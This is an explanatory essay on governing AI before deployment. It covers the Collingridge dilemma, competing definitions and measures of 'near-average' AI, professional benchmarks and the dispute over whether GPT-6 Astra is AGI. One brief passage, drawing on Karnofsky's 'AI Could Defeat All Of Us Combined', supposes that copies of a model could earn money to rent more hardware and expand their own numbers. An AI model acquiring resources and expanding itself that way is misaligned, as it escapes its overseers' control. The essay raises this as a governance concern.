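# Near-average AI and the case for governing before deployment

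## The question and the terms it uses

Anticipatory governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means building rules, institutions and skills for AI systems before anyone knows what their full effects will be. One argument for it is that AI may match the average person across most mental work some time before it matches experts, and may do so before legislatures, regulators and employers are ready. If so, some rules have to be in force before such systems go into use. Supporters and critics of early regulation disagree about nearly every step of this argument, including what "average" means and whether such systems already exist.

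In a hypothetical case, a company starts selling a system that does most office tasks about as well as an ordinary employee. It answers customers' letters, reconciles invoices, books travel and drafts passable contracts, though a good lawyer would draft better ones. That same morning, a committee of the national legislature meets for the first time to discuss such systems. Its members want to know who pays when the system sends money to the wrong account, and whether anyone outside the company should have tested it before a public agency used it on benefit claims. The committee will need two years to produce a statute and a staffed regulator, but an employer can install the system in an afternoon, and the company's own employees have already been using it for two months.

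Two measures, breadth and depth, describe what the company has built. Breadth is the range of mental tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Depth is how well it does a given task, measured against people who have the relevant skill. (The "levels" that researchers have proposed for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, use much the same two measures.) A near-average system has great breadth and moderate depth. It performs about as well as the median adult across most mental tasks, but not as well as experts. The argument below takes the median adult to be the median working-age adult in the whole population. By that standard, a system that reconciles invoices as well as an office worker with ten years' experience is well above average at that task, because the median working-age adult has never done it.

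### The life of a general-purpose model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A program that writes letters, summarises reports and produces computer code meets this definition, but a chess program does not. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connection strengths are numbers called weights. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One company's product can use another company's model, so rules about products and rules about models may apply to different companies.

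To train a model, developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

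Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so there is no clear point at which testing begins. Some tests measure usefulness, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Test results from before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in ordinary use.

In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the safety research organisation Apollo Research defines internal deployment as making a model or system available exclusively within the company that developed it. Apollo Research counts autonomous AI research and development among the most consequential uses of such a model. According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months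 before any public release. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

A limited release opens the model to selected outsiders. Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, advises developers of the most capable models to try them in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. In both cases, customers usually access the model over a network. It runs on computers the developer owns or rents, so the developer can monitor how people use it, and can change it or switch it off.

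Publishing the weights gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove its safeguards more easily and can run it without monitoring, but they also say open weights greatly benefit research and users with few resources.

Few models pass through all of these stages in order. Many developers never publish weights, and a system on general release keeps changing as its developer updates it. "Deployment" means putting a system to use, so the word is ambiguous in any proposal for rules "before deployment". In the invented case, the committee meets on the day of general release, two months after internal deployment began. Undeployed systems can also be dangerous. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do,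 objects to treating them as completely safe. It wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test earlier for dangerous ones.

### Anticipatory and reactive governance

*Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, defines governance to include norms, policies, processes and institutions as well as laws. Reactive governance makes or applies rules in response to observed harms. Much ordinary law works this way. When a court awards damages to someone who was injured, for example, other firms take note. The advantage of reactive governance is that rule-makers know what they are correcting. The committee in the invented case has no observed harm to respond to yet, but its regulator will have two years of complaints to read by the time it opens.

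Anticipatory governance means building rules, institutions and capacities before a technology's effects are known, with some means of revising them. The term owes much to David Guston, a political scientist who worked on nanotechnology in the 2000s, when the field had few products despite large promises. In a conference presentation, *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), Guston calls it a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". His article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) keeps this definition and names the abilities that make up the capacity. Foresight is thinking about possible futures, engagement brings the public and policymakers into the discussion, and integration means that social scientists and laboratory scientists work together during the research.

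The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes anticipation as asking questions about plausible futures in order to act in the present. People often mistake this for prediction. Guston objects that "anticipate" is not a synonym for "predict", since it comes from Latin words for taking something beforehand and is related to "capacity". A town that pays for a fire brigade judges that fires are likely enough and bad enough to justify the expense. That is still a claim about the future, but a much weaker one than predicting which house will burn.

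Governing before deployment is also often confused with prohibition. Guston distinguishes his approach both from the older view that industry applies what science finds and people adapt, and from the moratoriums that campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth proposed for nanotechnology. Between these positions he lists many instruments, including licensing, liability, testing, research funding, standards and codes of conduct. For AI, one such instrument is the if-then commitment, a promise or rule that a stated safeguard applies once a stated capability is found. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model generally if tests show that it can break into well-defended networks. Until a test shows that, the commitment requires little of the developer beyond the testing.

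Governments have taken up the idea in a broader form. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (roughly, organised foresight), engagement with the people affected, regulation that adapts, and international cooperation. It cites generative AI, whose release surprised many, as evidence that anticipation is needed. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 European experts about AI policy in 2024 and found agreement that the durability of AI law would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but the finding suggests why the definition mentions capacities as well as rules, since even a timely law does little if nobody at the regulator can read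 a test report.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the standard difficulty with governing a technology early. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

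Croy (1996) sets out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. A society can try to predict the consequences or react to them as they unfold. Prediction fails because early forecasts are unreliable, and reaction fails because the developed technology has become hard to change. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then cities, jobs and habits had grown up around the car.

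Collingridge called this hardening "entrenchment". Technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political cause, which is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control. The office system would probably become entrenched in the same way. Two years after the sale, firms would have rebuilt their billing around it and not replaced the clerks who left, and its maker would have customers who would lobby on its behalf.

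Collingridge's remedy was to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer corrigible decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at small cost. In practice, according to Genus and Stirling, this means keeping several technical options open, favouring options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown, and moving in small steps. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can say how much of it to buy without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's answer is to treat foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was also new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908.

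Researchers therefore disagree about how foreseeable the effects of AI are. Ojanen and colleagues think the dilemma is perhaps most apparent in AI, since the risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until the systems are in use at scale. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more hopeful about a limited kind of foresight. He gives up on predicting how things will turn out overall and suggests that analysts instead take plausible extensions of current systems, hold present institutions roughly fixed, and ask which features would make particular harms or benefits more likely. Policymakers who must choose under such uncertainty face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

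### The argument in numbered form

Lazar holds that anticipation is most worthwhile where progress is rapid, discoveries may reach society quickly, the possible outcomes differ widely, and there are levers to pull in advance. He believes AI meets these conditions, while granting that the one about speed is contentious. The argument about near-average systems is more specific:

1. Systems that perform about as well as the median working-age adult across most mental tasks can arrive before systems that match experts across them, and they can arrive soon.
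2. Near-average systems matter enough to need rules.
3. Preparing those rules, and the institutions to apply them, takes longer than the warning that the systems are coming.
4. Some of the harm comes before deployment, or nobody can undo it afterwards.

Therefore some governance must precede deployment.

Whether rules are ready in time depends on three intervals. Warning time, *W*, is the interval between a credible sign that a capability is coming and its arrival. Lead time, *L*, is the interval between a decision to prepare and the moment the preparation works. If the decision comes some delay *d* after the sign, the capability is present without working rules for *d* + *L* − *W*; a result of zero or less means that the rules were ready in time. Suppose that a credible sign of the office system appeared ten months before the sale. A legislature with a lead time of 24 months that began at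 once would have left a gap of 14 months. The committee waited until the day of sale, so *d* is also ten months and the gap is 24 months. If arrival is counted from the first internal use, the gap is 26 months.

If near-average systems matter, and if some of their harm is early or permanent, then certain rules must be in force before deployment, even if there is plenty of time to write them. The claims about arrival and warning imply that work on those rules must start while the evidence is still incomplete. The conclusion is modest, since "some governance" could be just a duty to report test results. Whether it must come before general release or before internal use depends on where the harm falls. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that rules made this early would do more good than harm.

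There are three main replies. The first is that timelines are longer than proponents suppose, so legislators can wait for better evidence and still be ready. The second is that deployment is gradual, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments, takes years even after a capable system goes on sale, and institutions can adapt along the way. The third is that early rules do harm by fixing mistaken guesses in law and holding back useful systems.

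## What "near the human average" means and how today's systems compare

The argument's first premise compares AI systems with the median working-age adult in the whole population. Public discussion is rarely so exact. The popular version of the idea comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2023 described AGI as something like a "median human" that a firm could hire as a co-worker. This description combines the median person with the person a firm would hire, and their abilities can differ greatly, because a firm that needs a contract drafted will hire someone who has drafted one before.

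### Three readings of "average"

The whole-population reading compares the system with the median of all adults, including those who have never tried the task. Researchers generally use medians and percentiles because a few outstanding performers can pull a mean upwards. The skilled-adult reading compares the system only with adults who have the skill. For bookkeeping, that group would include the treasurer of a village sports club as well as accountants. The professional reading compares the system only with people who do the task for a living.

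These standards differ more when fewer adults have the skill. Suppose a share *s* of adults can do a task, and a system outperforms a fraction *q* of them. If it also outperforms everyone who cannot do the task, it outperforms a fraction (1 − *s*) + *s* × *q* of all adults. For example, if one adult in ten can draft a usable contract, a system that drafts worse than 95% of those people (*q* = 0.05) still outperforms 90.5% of all adults. Whenever fewer than half of adults have a skill, any system that can do the task beats the whole-population median. The two standards are close only for common skills. If nine adults in ten can write a clear letter, a system has to outperform about 44% of them to beat the median adult.

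So comparing AI with the whole population sets a low bar for specialised work and a serious one only for things that nearly everyone can do. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before OpenAI released its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, Todd dismisses comparisons with randomly selected people as uninteresting. He points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists, and an AI system has to compete with them.

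A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans are meant. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that it also leaves open the choice of tasks and the conditions of access and effort, and argues that these unstated choices largely determine whether a system meets the standard. For example, an ordinary adult with a spreadsheet and a free afternoon is much harder to outperform than the same adult with a pencil and five minutes.

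### Breadth and depth in "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to fix these settings. It sorts systems into a matrix, with columns for breadth and rows for depth. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The revised version of the paper names the levels of depth as follows.

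| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
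| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From the "Competent" level upwards, Morris and colleagues compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge English writing, for instance, only against adults who are literate and fluent in English.

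The paper accounts for language models' uneven abilities by giving a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better or worse on the rest. It estimated that in September 2023 the leading chatbots were already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. It therefore rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

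Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most." They expect it to be very high but short of 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks and still count as generally intelligent. They leave the exact share and the list of tasks to future research, and they did not build a test. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot do adequately is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. This is in tension with a rule that requires only most tasks, because a single everyday failure could either disqualify a system or count as one of the permitted exceptions, depending on how strictly the rule is read. People who disagree about current models often disagree about how strict to be.

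Two other choices in the paper affect how its levels apply to policy. It rates a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal and social obstacles to deployment have nothing to do with ability. It also says test conditions should resemble real use. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 draws better than most people, so the paper rates it "Expert" in principle, but suggests it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users cannot write the instructions that bring out its best work.

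A near-average system in the whole-population sense falls between the lowest two general levels, "Emerging" and "Competent". It must come close to "Competent" on skills that nearly everyone has, such as following written directions, but only needs to be "Emerging" on rare skills. The office system in the invented case probably qualifies as near-average, since the ordinary employee it matches is already a skilled adult. It would be "Competent AGI" only if it also did well outside the office.

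### A profile instead of a single score

Three years later, another Google DeepMind team proposed a way to measure this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these building blocks.

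The protocol has three stages. First, testers run the AI system through many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the developer cannot have trained the system on the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of error, since a badly worded task or chance can shift the score.

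Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school. This is close to the whole-population reading, but it leaves out adults with less schooling, so its median is probably somewhat higher. "Levels of AGI", a paper from the same laboratory, instead limits the comparison on each task to people who have practised it.

Three hypothetical systems show why a profile is more informative than an average. System A is at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties. System B is at the 60th percentile on nine of them and at the 10th on memory. System C is at the 95th percentile on five and at the 15th on the other five. Each averages 55, so a single score would rank them as equal and slightly above the typical person, though only A beats the median on every faculty. B would seem more capable than A at work that didn't depend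 on memory, but would struggle to recall what a customer had said last week. C would do some tasks extremely well and fail at some simple ones.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system like A to perform well in many real situations, and a system with even one faculty below the median to struggle in some. Their standard for "near average" is therefore stricter than a rule about most tasks, which B would pass. Their claim is a hypothesis, however. The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and good tests do not yet exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also advise anyone deploying a system for a particular job to test it on that job, whatever its profile.

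### The AGI Score and its critics

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues went further in *A Definition of AGI*, publishing scores for two OpenAI models in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each a weight of 10%. A system earns points for the narrower skills within each ability, and a total of 100% means AGI.

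| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

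The zeros for long-term memory storage come from tasks that most adults find easy, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or summarising the end of a story they read yesterday. GPT-5 could solve calculus problems, but it kept nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplied it again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that developers hide the weakness by giving the model very large amounts of text at once. The researchers expect this workaround to fail on tasks where context builds up over days or weeks.

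GPT-5's 57% is a share of points, so it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people. The paper gives no human score for comparison. It describes 100% as the mark of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree implies. The median working-age adult would surely lose points on calculus and might lose more on art history. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this paper, for lacking robust human comparisons.

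Hendrycks and colleagues concede other limits. Their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, and equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Much of the grading rests on judgement, so different people could reach different totals. The total can also mislead, since a system with no long-term memory could score 90%, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns that concession into a different formula. Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, in the way that a machine is limited by its weakest part. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 100,

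AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The final coherence score is the average height of the curve between those ends:

AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

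Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth to avoid dividing by zero. The formula distinguishes between the three imaginary systems, using their percentiles as scores, where the ordinary mean could not. The rows for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show Fourati's own results.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 55 on all ten | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
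| B: 60 on nine, 10 on one | 55 | 50 | 40 | 49 |
| C: 95 on five, 15 on five | 55 | 38 | 26 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary mean as 58%, against 57% in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

Nearly all of GPT-5's fall from 58 to 24 comes from one zero, in memory storage. Its other nine scores are fairly even, with an arithmetic mean of 63 and a geometric mean of 58. The size of the fall also depends on the tiny number that replaces the zero. With a replacement value of 1 point out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16. The formula therefore gives very different scores to a system that remembers almost nothing and one that remembers nothing, even though they would be hard to tell apart in use.

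Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The stronger versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on these puzzles, which is closer to his figure of 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because scores on a particular puzzle set can rise quickly without anything else changing as much. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 95% on the same puzzles.

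There seems to be no AGI Score for any 2026 model, so the published figures are a year old in a fast-moving field. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, released earlier in 2026, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if software around it managed its files and notes, but he doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in its coding tool that lets Astra keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work. Whether this would earn points for long-term memory depends on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such features as workarounds that mask a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in, so good notes would count as memory.

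### Systems against working professionals

Ability tests do not show whether a system can do a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines tests that come closer, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both compare AI output with the work of paid professionals.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations contributed from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting wins or ties in about 71% of comparisons for GPT-5.2.

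Later figures are harder to compare with human performance. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an offshoot called GDPval-AA, which leaves out the human expert. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, two models answer the same prompt, a third model picks the better answer, and the results feed an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. GPT-5.2 led an early table with 1428 points. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-5.5, first with 1785. These ratings show which models tend to beat others, but not where human work would rank. OpenAI's benchmark tables for Astra contain no GDPval result.

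The Remote Labor Index tests longer work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI collected real commissions from the freelance market in fields such as architecture, video animation, graphic design, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent more than $140,000 and over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of nearly $600 and about 25 hours each. An AI agent (a system that can operate software and carry out a task in many steps) attempts each whole project from the client's brief.

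Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work and grade it as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard a client would accept. Scale Labs reports that three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet or exceed the standard.

*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent at the time completed 2.5% of its projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that in a 2026 update, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the rest, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant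 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls the newest models substantially better than their predecessors at real freelance work, which is fair, though even Fable 5 still fails at about five projects in six.

The two benchmarks give such different impressions partly because their tasks differ. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, and the prompt supplies what the model needs. A freelance commission in the index may require several kinds of software, visual judgement and many files that have to fit together. Even these commissions leave out parts of an employee's work, such as finding out what the client wants, noticing when the brief is wrong and remembering what went badly last time. Brand and Burnham describe the tasks in such benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

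Under the whole-population reading, the comparison is with the median working-age adult, who would probably complete almost none of the 240 projects to a professional standard. Few people can model a building in design software, and fewer still can also animate a video and program a game. Nobody has tested this, but if the guess is right, Fable 5's 16% on the index puts it far above the median adult, though still far below the professionals it is measured against.

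### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that people might later date its arrival to this model (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met their definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

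The claim rested partly on Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that managed its memory. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, the testers recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the players who completed it. Because it counts only those players, the baseline is close to the skilled-adult reading of "human average", even though the testers recruited from the general public. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, since the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

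OpenAI's other evidence mostly compares AI models with each other. The tables in its announcement have columns for Astra and several rival models, but none for people. They show Astra scoring 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of office automation, but not how an ordinary office worker would score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed several of the figures by the day after publishing them.

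Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but he did not name any. If he is right, Astra fails the strict test in "Levels of AGI", though a few trivial failures would not stop it from being "Competent" at most tasks. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

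Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and she asked why economic value should be the threshold for intelligence. OpenAI has also spoken of systems "generally smarter than humans", and she responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She thinks the public evidence cannot establish that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This is a good point, but by the same reasoning nobody could establish that Astra is not AGI.

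Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He was less dismissive of the model itself. A poster named gleem in the discussion thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying that several reports suggested a genuine advance. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the definition behind the AGI Score and then pointed to a more demanding list of ten requirements.

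The term "competent AGI" can easily mislead because Forrester and DeepMind define it differently. Forrester's criteria, published in August 2025, describe a system that learns, collaborates and builds tools within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester concludes that such a system is here, though by its account Astra barely meets the learning criterion, since it loses what it learns when the session ends, and its ability to collaborate is limited. In the DeepMind matrix, "competent AGI" means a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet Forrester's standard and fall far short of DeepMind's.

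Shortly before the launch, Altman himself had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Walsh replied that the term matters a good deal to a company that needs investors, and OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia, whose chief executive also declared that AGI had arrived, is a major OpenAI partner. Aguilera Briones sensibly argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from the verdict, but that it is a poor public standard until someone independent can check and revise it.

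### Which readings today's systems meet

AI systems have clearly passed the whole-population median on many individual tasks. Any working system does so on a task that fewer than half of adults can do. If "most mental tasks" means a list of the specialised tasks that people do at work, near-average systems in this sense very probably exist already.

The answer is less certain for the things almost every adult does in a normal week. Todd's essay names several that the systems of early 2026 did worse than nearly all humans, including managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat, and learning from experience over weeks. Astra's results on operating a computer suggest that another item on his list, simple web navigation, may be out of date. There is no good measurement of the newest models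 on the others. Burnell and colleagues have designed a test that would settle the question by giving a representative sample of adults and a current system the same broad set of tasks, but nobody has published results for it.

If "near the human average" means matching the median skilled adult, some models did so at short essays and simple programs in 2023, and models have since done so at more tasks. Nobody knows whether they now do so at most cognitive tasks, because the benchmark that "Levels of AGI" calls for does not exist. A stricter standard is a well-educated adult with no serious gaps. GPT-5 fell well short of that standard in 2025, and later models have not been scored against it.

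Under the professional reading, the evidence is better and the results are mixed. According to OpenAI's own figures, by the end of 2025 its model matched or beat experts in most comparisons on self-contained tasks that end in a document. Systems have not met the standard on complete freelance commissions, where the best published success rate is about one in six, up more than sixfold from the benchmark's first result.

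The same model can be expert at mathematics, average at writing letters and worse than a schoolchild at remembering what happened the day before, so there may be no single day on which it becomes near-average. This complicates the premise that average systems come before expert ones. A law that took effect "when AI reaches the human average" would be unworkable until its drafters specified which adults, which tasks and what tools they meant.

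## Why broad but not expert ability could call for rules

An employer can hire a person of ordinary ability without consulting a regulator. If near-average AI systems need rules of their own, as the second premise claims, the reason must be some difference between these systems and people of similar ability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists several differences. An AI system does not tire, its owner can speed it up by adding computing power, and anyone who holds the weights can copy it along with everything it has learned.

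Aguirre, a physics professor who wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI, concedes that AI at about the average human level has so far "integrated relatively smoothly". In the essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, written in March 2025, he says this is because most users treat it as a clever temporary worker with limited skills. There are at least five reasons why this might not last, and each has a serious objection.

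### Many copies of one model

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has trained one usually has the hardware to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimated how many in a 2022 essay for his blog, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely can do. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication) and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training computation could have paid for:

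10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Three hundred million copies could run for one year. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so this would be like adding 6% to it. He expected the number of copies to grow, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running the system takes a tenth of the compute in the central estimate of Cotra's report, and changing that input alone to match the report would reduce the total to about 30 million copies. (He notes that the report's other central estimates, which assume the system arrives later and takes more compute to train, would raise it.) For GPT-4, an older model, the same calculation gives roughly 200 copies running for a year. Aguirre estimates that training it took about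 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that running it at the speed of human thought takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Companies have since bought far more hardware than GPT-4's training required. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, calls it a speculative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. In 2026 Anthropic reported a much lower number of agents in actual use, about 30,000 at a time, but this covers only one of its internal platforms and counts running programs rather than human equivalents.

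The number of agents could rise quickly without any new hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. If that continued for another year, a budget that now covers 30,000 agents would cover nearly 400,000 of the same ability.

But Karnofsky's example does not apply directly to near-average systems, because he imagined copies with the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and software engineers. A thousand average chess players who pool their ideas will still lose to a grandmaster. Similarly, a thousand copies of a near-average system may be no better at designing a new drug than one copy.

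Near-average systems can produce submissions in large volumes, and some institutions depend on that volume staying low. Aguirre asks what would happen to the courts if filing a lawsuit cost almost nothing. A court with ten judges can function because each claim takes somebody a day or two to prepare, which discourages most people with weak cases. A near-average system can draft a passable claim in minutes. Even weak claims can delay everyone else's, and the same is true of benefit appeals, planning objections and fraudulent invoices.

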